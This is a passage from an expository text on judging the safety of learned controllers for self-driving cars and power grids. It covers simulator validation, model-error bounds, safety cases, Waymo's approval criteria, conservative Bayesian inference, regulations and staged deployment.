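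A thousand test cascades are also too few to judge the controller on rare ones. A kind of cascade that occurs once in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the test. Splitting would suit this problem because the simulator is random and its cascades come in generations. The evaluator could use it to estimate the probability of losing, say, a third of demand with the controller on and with it off. The evaluator would have to measure severity by lost demand or overloading instead of the number of open lines, because this controller opens lines on purpose.

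## Checking the simulator

Importance sampling and splitting estimate how often a controller fails in a simulator. Their error bars allow for too few runs, but not for a simulator that is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance that the calculation is flawed matters more than the number it produced. They were writing about global catastrophes, including the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but the arithmetic is the same for a car or a grid. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the calculation is badly wrong, $P_{\text{calc}}$ the failure probability it gives, and $P_{\text{bad}}$ the failure probability if it is wrong. The total is then

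$$P_{\text{total}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{calc}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{bad}}$$

Suppose a simulator gives one failure in a billion hours. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and in that case the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Then

$$P_{\text{total}} = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 10^{-4} \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-7}$$

The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the simulator's figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the possibility that the simulator is badly wrong. A redesign that made the controller ten times safer in the simulator would therefore lower the total by less than 1 percent, while halving the chance that the simulator is badly wrong would nearly halve the total.

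The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and nobody has measured the equivalent for driving or grid simulators. Ord and colleagues defend a figure of that size with evidence from other fields. One analysis estimated that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Software errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. For nine years, a search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that appeared only with very long lists.

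Doubt about the simulator raises the total probability when the estimate is one in a billion, because the true value has almost no room to be lower and a great deal to be higher. With a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as well mean that the true probability is lower. Some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent calculation reduces it. If another simulator also gives one in a billion, and its flaws are unrelated to the first one's, both are badly wrong only once in a million and the total falls to about 1.1 in a billion. If one flaw in ten is common to both, the total is about 1 in 90 million. The second case is more realistic because simulators often share equations, data and even code.

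### Four places to look for errors

A simulator only estimates how the controller and its surroundings behave, as He and colleagues point out. Dividing the possible errors into four groups helps with testing.

| Source of error | Example in driving | Example on a grid | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution $p$ | How often drivers cut in with a short gap | How often a storm takes out two lines | Fit $p$ to some years or cities and predict the counts in others |
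| Physics | Braking distance on a wet road | Voltage after a generator trips | Give the real equipment and the model identical inputs and compare the responses |
| Sensors | A pedestrian whom the camera misses at dusk | A voltage reading that arrives late | Run the same software on real recordings and on simulated copies of them |
| Reactions of others | A driver behind who brakes or overtakes | Relays and human operators | Stage the same move in both and compare the spread of responses |

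*NeuroNCAP* (2024) reports a sensor test of this kind, which ran two learned driving models on the original camera images from 14 recorded driving sequences and on computer-rendered versions of them. One model, UniAD, detected objects practically as well on the rendered images as on the real ones. The other, VAD, differed by roughly 3 points on a standard detection score. Each model's planned paths were about equally accurate on both sets of images. The same rendering can therefore be adequate for one controller and slightly off for another, so an evaluator has to repeat the test for each controller. Crash scenarios also require rendering a car that was never there, which is harder than re-rendering a view the camera recorded.

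To find out which error matters most, an evaluator can replace simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on two indoor tracks. They compared four set-ups:

1. a fully simulated car
2. the real car with simulated sensor data
3. the real car with real sensor data into which a program had inserted virtual obstacles
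4. the real car with real obstacles

The difference between set-ups 1 and 2 comes from the physics of the car, and the difference between 2 and 3 comes mostly from the sensors. Set-up 3 reproduced real failures best. Sensor errors changed the car's behaviour more than physics errors did, but this ranking may not hold for a loaded truck on ice, where a small error in the friction determines whether it stops in time.

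Most research on the gap between simulation and reality examines only part of it. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that 94 percent report some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 studies report more than one of the four families of measures: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Reporting several families does not by itself show that an error in, say, the sensor model changed a test's verdict. An evaluator who reads that a simulator is "validated" should ask which of the four families the validation covered.

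### The same tests in simulation and on a track

The most direct check is to run a scenario in the simulator and then with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a virtual copy of part of a test track in California. In their scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. They simulated 1,294 cases, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a case as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, and 2 percent of the cases were unsafe. They then picked seven cases and repeated them with a real Lincoln, driven by the open-source software Apollo, and a dummy pedestrian on a motorised platform.

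| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe by a small margin | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was clearly informative. Five of the eight runs of cases it marked unsafe were unsafe on the track, compared with one of the 15 runs of other cases, which is about nine times the rate. But these samples are small, and the results are compatible with true shares of 24 to 91 percent for the first group and up to 32 percent for the second. The real ranges are wider, because repeated runs of the same case are not independent.

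The single miss deserves more attention than the three false alarms because most scenarios pass. If 1 in 15 of all cases that passed in simulation were unsafe in reality, the true share of unsafe cases would be about 8 percent instead of 2, and the simulator would have passed most of them. The true share is probably lower than 8 percent, since ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen for being close to the limit. In the missed case, the simulated distance was 5.85 metres. The first run on the track gave 1.94 metres, apparently because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. The next two runs gave 6.36 and 5.73 metres, so an evaluator who had seen only those two would have reported close agreement with the simulation.

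Fremont and colleagues fed the recorded timings from four track runs back into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. They measured the difference between two paths by their largest mismatch, in metres or seconds. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed by 1 to 4. Randomness in the software therefore explains some of the gap but not most of it. They listed other possible causes, including GPS errors in the starting position, sparser simulated lidar data, different computer hardware and a slight uphill slope. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick tests, but not yet to guarantee anything about the real car.

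Track time is scarce. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and another half-day was enough for around 25 runs. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study with a small-scale car, also found failures that appeared only in the real world. It recommends that real-world tests start with the scenarios that the car passed in simulation but in which its neural network was least certain. This targets failures that the simulator missed, which a search for simulated crashes can't reveal.

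### How far cascade simulators agree

Engineers can't cause a large blackout to test a cascade simulator, so they mostly compare simulators with each other and with past outages. *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (Bialek, Ciapessoni, Cirio et al., 2016), by an IEEE working group, reviews these comparisons. In one of them, a fast simulator and a detailed dynamic model of the Italian grid produced similar outages early in a cascade, when lines overload slowly, but not later. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* reports the same pattern for a dynamic simulator and a simpler one based on the DC approximation.

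Cotilla-Sanchez (2024), in *Modeling Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, put numbers on the disagreement. The two simulators were dcsimsep, which uses the DC approximation, and COSMIC, which also models generator dynamics and voltage. Each ran all 7,140 ways to lose two of the test grid's 120 lines, and an equal number of triple losses. For every cascade, let $A_i$ be the outages that followed in one simulator and $B_i$ those that followed in the other. The agreement is the share of outages that occur in both, averaged over the set of cascades $C$:

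$$R = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{|A_i \cup B_i|}$$

If one simulator trips lines 1, 2 and 3 and the other trips lines 2, 3 and 4, both trip 2 of the 4 lines involved, so the agreement for that cascade is 0.5.

| Initial outages | Cascades compared | Agreement $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 26 | 0.56 |
| Three lines | 77 | 0.17 |
| All | 103 | 0.27 |

The simulators share much of their code, and Cotilla-Sanchez had matched their overload settings, so two unrelated tools might agree even less. Demand losses were similar for small blackouts but diverged for medium and large ones. Yet each simulator matched the historical distribution of blackout sizes fairly well over part of its range. So two models can both produce realistic blackout sizes while disagreeing about most of the outages in a given blackout.

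This is a problem for splitting, which multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. A relative error in a late stage, where simulators agree least, affects the product as much as the same error in an early stage. If the last two factors are each three times too low, the result is nine times too low, and extra runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

In a wider comparison, *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues, 2018), the working group ran several widely used tools on the same test grid. The results showed common trends but differed enough that an engineer's choice of tool could change the recommendations.

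### Why a match on ordinary days is weak evidence

A check is informative only if a bad simulator would probably fail it. On an ordinary day, lines carry moderate loads, cars brake gently and hardly any relay comes near its threshold, so a simulator can reproduce that day accurately and still be wrong about what happens at the limits. The planning model that wrongly showed the western American grid to be stable in 1996 had matched ordinary days for years.

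Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a simulator is badly wrong about extremes. A good simulator would match ordinary data 95 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time, so by Bayes' rule a match reduces the suspicion only to 9.5 percent. Suppose instead that the evaluator checks extreme conditions, and that a good simulator passes this check 80 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent. One pass reduces the suspicion from 10 to 1.4 percent, and a second, independent pass reduces it to about 1 in 580. Reaching the 1 in 1,000 in the opening example would take a third. These percentages are invented, but they show that a few informative checks can reduce the suspicion more than many uninformative ones.

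An evaluator can test the simulator on a **withheld disaster** by tuning it without one past blackout or type of crash, then checking whether it predicts that event. Reproducing a blackout that the simulator was tuned to match is much weaker evidence. Bialek and colleagues doubt that tuning a model to a past blackout reliably improves decisions about other cascading failures, and *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) still treats whether it does as an open question. Both sources also note that complete data on past blackouts are rare.

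The simulator need not match the withheld event exactly, because a real grid can respond differently to the same fault on two different days. A line may trip at different currents on a cool morning and a hot afternoon. The evaluator can simulate the event many times, varying the uncertain thresholds, and see where the real outcome falls among the results. If it is worse than 99 percent of the simulated outcomes, the simulator is probably too mild. The working group likewise treats a mismatch in overall statistics as evidence against a simulator. A simulator that never produces the heavy tail of blackout sizes is not valid for long cascades, though it may still be wrong even if it does produce the tail.

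**Component tests at the limits.** A laboratory can test a single part in conditions that the whole system almost never meets, such as a tyre on wet ice or a relay at its tripping voltage. A bench test with several voltage dips in quick succession would have exposed the counter in South Australia's wind turbines before the storm. Bialek and colleagues recommend choosing which parts to test by sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time and recording how much the result changes. Assumptions that barely affect the result need little attention. But component tests can't reveal errors in how the parts interact, and cascades consist largely of interactions.

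Before a staged test, the evaluator writes down what the simulator predicts, with a range, and what result would count against it. Someone then stages the event, for example by moving a dummy into the road or having an operator disconnect a generator on a quiet night. Fixing the prediction beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting the friction or the load model until the simulation matches the result. Fremont and colleagues came close to this, since they simulated their seven cases before driving them, but the simulator gave one distance per case and no range. Had it predicted at most a 5 percent chance of an unsafe run in the case that went wrong, the probability of one or more unsafe runs in three would have been at most 14 percent. That would justify doing more runs but not rejecting the simulator. Staged tests also have to stop short of a disaster, so evaluators always have to extrapolate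 to some extent.

### Carrying the doubt into the result

Whatever doubt remains after these checks should appear in the reported number. For errors in the natural distribution, the evaluator can state how far the true distribution might lie from $p$ and report the highest failure probability within that distance. This is a distributionally robust bound:

$$P_{\text{worst}} = \max_{p'\,:\;D(p',\,p)\,\le\,\delta}\ \int_F p'(x)\,dx$$

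A common choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn $p$ into $p'$. For example, a grid controller might face three kinds of day.

| Kind of day | Share of days under $p$ | Chance of failure on such a day | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 1 in 100 million | 98.8% |
| Cold and calm | 1.0% | 1 in a million | 1.0% |
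| Violent storm | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

Under $p$, the controller fails with a probability of 1.02 in a million per day, or about once in 2,700 years. With $\delta = 0.001$, the worst case moves 0.1 percent of days from ordinary to stormy, which raises the probability to 2.02 in a million per day, or about once in 1,400 years.

The data can guide the choice of $\delta$. If 20 years of weather records contain seven such storms, the 95 percent Poisson range for the count is 2.8 to 14.4, so the share of stormy days could be as high as 0.2 percent. A $\delta$ of 0.001 covers that uncertainty, but the evaluator would have to add an allowance for a changing climate.

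The bound depends heavily on which parts of $p$ may vary. The example keeps the mix of storms fixed and changes only how many there are. If the same 0.1 percent of probability could move to any scenario, the worst case would put it on scenarios in which the controller always fails. The bound would then be about 1 in 1,000 per day, which is a thousand times the original estimate and useless for a decision. For rare events, it is often more practical to limit how many times more likely a scenario can be than $p$ implies. If that limit is two, the failure probability can at most double. But this approach assumes that any scenario with zero probability under $p$ really has zero probability.

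These calculations rarely need new simulations. An evaluator who used importance sampling can replace $p$ with $p'$ in the weights and reuse the stored runs, although this won't recover failures that the sampler missed. Uncertain physical constants, such as tyre friction or relay thresholds, can become part of the scenario $x$, so the bound covers them too. Others' reactions are harder to handle because they depend on what the controller does, so a distribution recorded with human drivers may not apply. He and colleagues suggest treating such variables as adversarial, within limits set by law and expert knowledge, and evaluating the reasonable worst case.

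No bound of this kind covers a mechanism that the simulator lacks. For that, the evaluator can add the term from the model-error argument. With a chance $\varepsilon$ of a serious omission and a failure probability $P_{\text{bad}}$ if there is one,

$$P_{\text{total}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{worst}} + \varepsilon\,P_{\text{bad}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $P_{\text{bad}}$ are both 1 in 1,000, the total rises to 3.02 in a million per day, or once in about 900 years. This is three times the simulator's figure, and each step shows which assumption is responsible for the increase. The last term is the least certain because $\varepsilon$ and $P_{\text{bad}}$ are judgements, but leaving it out would mean assuming that $\varepsilon$ is zero, which is also a judgement.

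### Finding faults with a flawed simulator

An inaccurate simulator can still be useful. Engineers can check a fault found in simulation by reading the code or repeating the case on a track, and a false alarm takes them perhaps a day. Autoware's developers, for example, fixed the roundabout fault that the Michigan tests found. Bialek and colleagues describe a cascade tool that tested about 31,000 multiple outages on a 50,000-bus model of the eastern North American grid. Its results agreed with earlier manual studies of some extreme events, and it also found potential cascade triggers that the utilities had not known about.

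Simulators that produce different cascades may still identify the same weak points. In the comparison by Cotilla-Sanchez, all ten lines that most often started cascades in dcsimsep were among the top 13 in COSMIC. Four of the five lines that most often tripped afterwards were also the same. A utility would have chosen similar lines to reinforce using either simulator. Part of this overlap may come from the code they share.

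The evidence that flawed simulators rank controllers correctly is weaker, since this comparison ranked lines rather than controllers. Ranking works when an error affects both controllers equally, as it often does for two releases of the same software. It can fail when the controllers rely on different things. Suppose controller A relies on cameras, while controller B also uses lidar. In simulation, A fails twice per million miles and B three times, so A looks better. If the simulated camera images are too clean, and this hides four failures per million miles for A but only one for B, the true rates are six for A and four for B, and B is better.

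Cotilla-Sanchez recommends using simulators with different levels of detail side by side. To check a ranking, the evaluator can repeat the comparison in each simulator, then vary the sensors, the physics and the other agents' reactions within the ranges that the tests allow. If B ranks ahead of A, reversing the original order, under some plausible setting, the next track test should measure that setting.

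## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

None of the methods described so far is enough on its own to decide whether a controller may operate. A failure-free operating record is evidence only against failures common enough to have shown up in it, a search finds faults but doesn't measure how often they occur, and a calculated probability is only as good as the simulator used to produce it. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

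### How a safety case works

Suppose a company wants to let a program switch lines on a local grid without asking a dispatcher. The main claim might be that the program, on this grid and with the present equipment, will cause at most one blackout in 50 years. The company would divide this into smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- The program's safety filter blocks every action that would overload a line or push a voltage out of range (tests of the filter).
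- The simulator is accurate close to the limits of the equipment (bench tests of relays, and a past blackout withheld from the tuning).
- Blackouts are rare enough in that simulator (importance sampling or splitting).
- Dispatchers can disconnect the program in time if it misbehaves (drills).

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. For instance, a bench test of a relay doesn't show how the relay will behave on the grid if the owner has since changed its settings.

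Doubts about separate claims add up. If the argument needs all four claims and the evaluator has 95 percent confidence in each, confidence in the main claim could be as low as 80 percent. With ten such claims, it could be as low as 50 percent. A second piece of evidence for the same claim reduces the doubt only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

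The most detailed public account of an approval process comes from Waymo. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it deploys a new version of its driving system. These criteria also form the main branches of the company's safety case.

| Criterion | Numbers involved | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Risk target for each hazard; share of analyses completed | Whether the analyses are deep enough |
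| Cybersecurity | None specified | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Pass or fail on each requirement | How much risk a failed requirement poses |
| Collision avoidance testing | Minimum scores against a reference driver | Which reference and scenarios to use |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, against a human benchmark | How far to trust the prediction |
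| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing | How fleet size should change the targets |
| Traffic rules | Test scores; violations per mile or per encounter | What the law requires; review of sample events |
| Vulnerable road users | Results from the other criteria | Whether the overall performance is good enough |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of known dangerous scenarios | How many remain undiscovered |
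| Conservative severity estimates | Share of bugs resolved | Worst plausible result of each bug |
| Risk management | Open issues and missed deadlines | Likelihood and severity of each risk |
| Field safety | None specified | Whether to restrict or suspend the service |

The criteria for collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, impeded progress and traffic rules mainly compare a score or rate with a target. One reference driver for the collision avoidance tests is a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the danger, a stricter standard than the average driver. Most of the other criteria depend on experts' ratings or on whether staff have completed a process.

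At Waymo, each method has an owner, who reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reads the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets before each review, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

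No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues describe a "qualitative aggregation" and argue that nobody can yet add up such different risks in a single number. That is fair, but it means two competent boards could reach different decisions from the same results. They also leave out the targets because, they say, industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore check whether Waymo's list has obvious gaps, but not how strict the targets are, by how much a release passed, or whether the board overrode a bad result. They can check Waymo's crash statistics only after the public has borne the risk.

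Even a sensible criterion can miss a rare event. Strandings are on the list, but their rate on ordinary days was a poor guide to what would happen in the San Francisco power cut. Almost two years earlier, Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, had named such an event as something that could disable hundreds of cars at once.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

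Waymo's board weighs its evidence by discussion. Strigini, Zhao and other researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference to do part of this mathematically. It combines what an evaluator believed before road testing with the failure-free miles that followed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in such detail, and the answer depends heavily on the prior when the record contains no failures.

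In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the evaluator only for a prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most $p$, which is a looser limit than $\epsilon$. The worst prior after a failure-free record has just two possible rates. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above $p$, where the claim is false but the car is as likely as possible to have survived the test. After $n$ miles without a failure, confidence in the claim is then at least

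$$C = \frac{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta\,e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-pn}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives the distance required:

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues test the claim that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In their example, the engineering goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the required confidence is 95 percent. The 10 and 90 percent rows below are their results, and the other rows follow from the formula.

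| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Relying on the driving record alone takes 275 million miles. A well-supported prior belief of 90 percent reduces that distance by three-quarters, while a weak one increases it. The distances calculated with and without a prior belief are not strictly comparable, because only the Bayesian 95 percent is the probability that the claim is true.

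With the same 90 percent belief, a grid controller would have to run for about 38 years without a blackout to support a claim of at most one blackout every 50 years. That is much less than 150 years, but still too long to wait.

The amount of testing needed depends heavily on the prior. In the last row of the table, an evaluator who starts out 95 percent confident needs no test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior partly on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Driverless cars have little such history. When Favarò and colleagues wrote their paper, Waymo was the only company in the United States operating them at scale. A simple emergency-stop system, built separately from the learned software, gives better grounds for confidence because engineers can verify it by established methods. Even with one, 90 percent confidence that a car is a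 hundred times safer than human drivers is hard to justify from the evidence available before road testing.

### When someone dies, or the car moves to a new city

By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for the record alone. The evaluator has claimed only that the car probably meets the goal, and after a death, the worst prior consistent with that claim assumes that a car meeting the goal is almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. A car that good would hardly ever kill anyone, so under this prior the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. If the evaluator can defend a lowest rate of one death in $10^{11}$ miles, the requirement falls to about 710 million miles.

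When a car moves to a new city or gets new software, the evaluator has to decide how many of its old miles still count. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that it needs no further miles in city B if the evaluator is certain that B is no more dangerous for it than A, about 19 million if the evaluator is 99 percent confident, and about 170 million if the evaluator is 80 percent confident. The last figure is higher than the car needed in city A because the evaluator's strong belief in the engineering goal applied only to A.

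Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in context A make it harder to approve the car for context B. The worst-case prior includes the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in A but slightly too dangerous to approve in B, and an extremely long clean record in A makes that possibility more likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, although the evaluator was 90 percent confident that summer was no worse.

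Insurers make a similar compromise. When pricing Waymo's risk, Jang estimated how much weight to give each city's own crash record. The estimates ranged from 12 to 46 percent, with the remaining weight going to the average over the whole portfolio. Combining the two predicted crashes better than treating every city separately.

Like the zero-failure bound, these calculations don't cover a fault that strikes a whole fleet on the same day.

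### What counts as safe enough?

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle how much risk to accept. The main proposals are that the controller should cause less harm on average than people do, pose no unreasonable risk in any class of situation, or keep the probability of a catastrophic loss below a fixed limit.

The three tests can give different results for the same controller. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers kill 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians, while a fleet of driverless cars would kill 30 people in cars and 20 pedestrians. The fleet passes the first test because total deaths fall by half, but it probably fails the second because it kills twice as many pedestrians. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty update kills 500 people in a day, expected deaths rise by only 0.5, but the fleet would fail a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000 on the chance of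 such a disaster.

Koopman and Widen agree that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a human driver, but they don't think this should be the only test. They expect that the public would not accept a fleet that halved road deaths if every remaining victim were a child getting on or off a school bus. They also object to crediting the software with the benefits of other equipment. A new car with automatic emergency braking may be safer than the average car on the road even if turning on its self-driving software makes it more dangerous.

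They therefore propose six conditions together:

1. Less harm than human drivers cause in comparable vehicles and conditions.
2. No shift of risk onto vulnerable groups.
3. Almost no driving that would count as negligent if a person did it.
4. Conformity with the industry's safety standards.
5. No unreasonable risk in any particular behaviour.
6. Attention to fairness, openness and who is accountable.

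They also argued that the companies had driven too few miles for anyone to measure a reduction in deaths. That was true in early 2024, when robotaxi companies each claimed one to three million miles. It is less true now, although Waymo still reports no significant result for deaths alone.

The usual argument against waiting is that delay also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute it to a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea of deploying driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers. The strength of the argument depends on the size of the fleet. If a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and is 10 percent safer than human drivers, delaying it for a year leads to about 0.1 additional deaths. If it drives a trillion miles, the figure is about 1,090. But delaying a small fleet may delay the large one by just as long, in which case the larger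 figure applies. A pilot with strict limits lets the company keep learning while exposing few people to risk, so both sides have reason to prefer it to waiting for perfection or deploying everywhere at once.

Requiring safety in every class of situation, not just on average, increases the amount of driving data needed to show it. If one class accounts for a tenth of the deaths human drivers cause, showing from the record that the car is no worse there takes 2.75 billion miles without a death of that kind. Evaluators can't wait for that, so they have to judge most classes from scenario tests and compliance with traffic rules. The requirement still seems worth the extra work, because a high bar for average safety alone does not protect a minority of road users.

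He and colleagues favour a fixed threshold, like the one for aircraft, that the failure probability must be proven to stay below. For power grids, a limit on catastrophes makes more sense than a comparison of average losses, because average losses are hard to estimate from a few decades of records. An evaluator can at least state a maximum acceptable probability of losing, say, half of all demand.

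### What the rules for vehicles require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with much the same technical content. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can adopt through their own laws.

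The binding version can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to do so in about a month. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The rules require a manufacturer to:

- run a safety management system that auditors can inspect;
- submit a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
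- show that its simulators and other test environments are credible;
- test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- record safety-relevant data, monitor the cars in use and report serious events.

They rely more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This suits rare failures, because a fixed set of tests would miss them and a manufacturer could learn to pass the tests. But it leaves the standard vague. Draft wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets each manufacturer explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, without treating any approach as better than another. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the earliest date for a vote on the finished guidance. Until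 regulators have ruled on some real safety cases, nobody will know how demanding the standard is.

The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards by ordering recalls for particular defects. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* seeks public comment on the UN template.

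Industry standards fill in some of the detail, though they are not laws. ISO 34502, published in 2022, describes how to use scenarios to evaluate automated driving on motorways and similar roads, including how to identify dangerous situations that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, but sets no maximum crash rate. ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by parts that malfunction, and ISO 21448 with harm caused by parts that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera system that can't recognise a person in an unusual costume.

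### What the rules for grids require

Grid rules specify which events the network must withstand, but meeting them doesn't amount to approval of a particular learned controller. In North America, NERC's planning standard TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to study extreme events such as the loss of an entire substation or of every line along one route. If the study shows a cascade, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to carry any out. A newer standard, TPL-008-1, which the federal energy regulator approved in 2025, adds studies of extreme heat and cold based on at least 40 years of temperature data. By the zero-failure bound, a kind of weather absent from a 40-year record could still occur as often as once every 13 years.

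The EU's guideline on system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, requires operators to keep the grid secure after any single failure and after certain combinations with a common cause, such as the loss of two lines on the same tower, but not after unrelated failures that happen to coincide. The EU's AI Act lists AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk, and requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for such systems.

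An evaluator can use these lists of events, but has to rerun the studies with the new controller active. A grid that survived the loss of a substation under its old controls might not survive it if the new controller starts switching lines in response. The lists are also only a minimum, because removing components and checking for overloads would not have revealed Spain's overvoltage cascade.

### Starting with limited exposure

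A company can approve a new release for limited use first. Waymo's board limits the release's total mileage, divides that mileage among cities, and introduces the release in stages. It can also exclude conditions such as dense fog. Limiting mileage reduces expected harm, which is the product of the failure rate, the distance driven and the severity of each failure, and a company can control the distance precisely.

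Aviation has long built confidence in new aircraft in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new aircraft type may have made only about a thousand test flights when it is certified, while the fleet may later make tens of millions. The certifier only needs confidence in the first few aircraft for the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose the same approach for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022).

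A simple case shows why each stage should be modest. Suppose the evaluator is 90 percent confident that the software never causes a certain kind of disaster and has no idea how often it does so otherwise. Before any driving, the chance of a disaster in the first stage could be as high as 10 percent. After $n$ clean miles, the worst case for the next stage depends on its length:

| Length of the next stage | Highest possible chance of a disaster |
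|---|---|
| $0.1n$ | 0.4% |
| $n$ | 2.6% |
| $10n$ | 7.3% |

The worst failure rate differs from row to row and also from the one in the earlier calculation about human-level safety. Zhao and colleagues warn that an evaluator who reuses the worst prior from one question for another will get an overly optimistic answer.

The blog Safe Autonomy (2022) objects that this kind of reasoning exposes the public to undue risk. The people on the road during the first stage face the full 10 percent, and the company then uses their survival as evidence for the next stage. The blog proposes expanding as the safety case improves, not merely because nothing has gone wrong yet. The company can combine the two ideas by requiring both a clean stage and a stronger safety case before it expands, so that a lucky stage alone can't justify expansion.

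### An independent check on every action

Many designs separate the program that chooses actions from a simpler one that can veto them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this as a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer plans the car's path, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the fallback takes over after a rejection, for instance by stopping the car safely.

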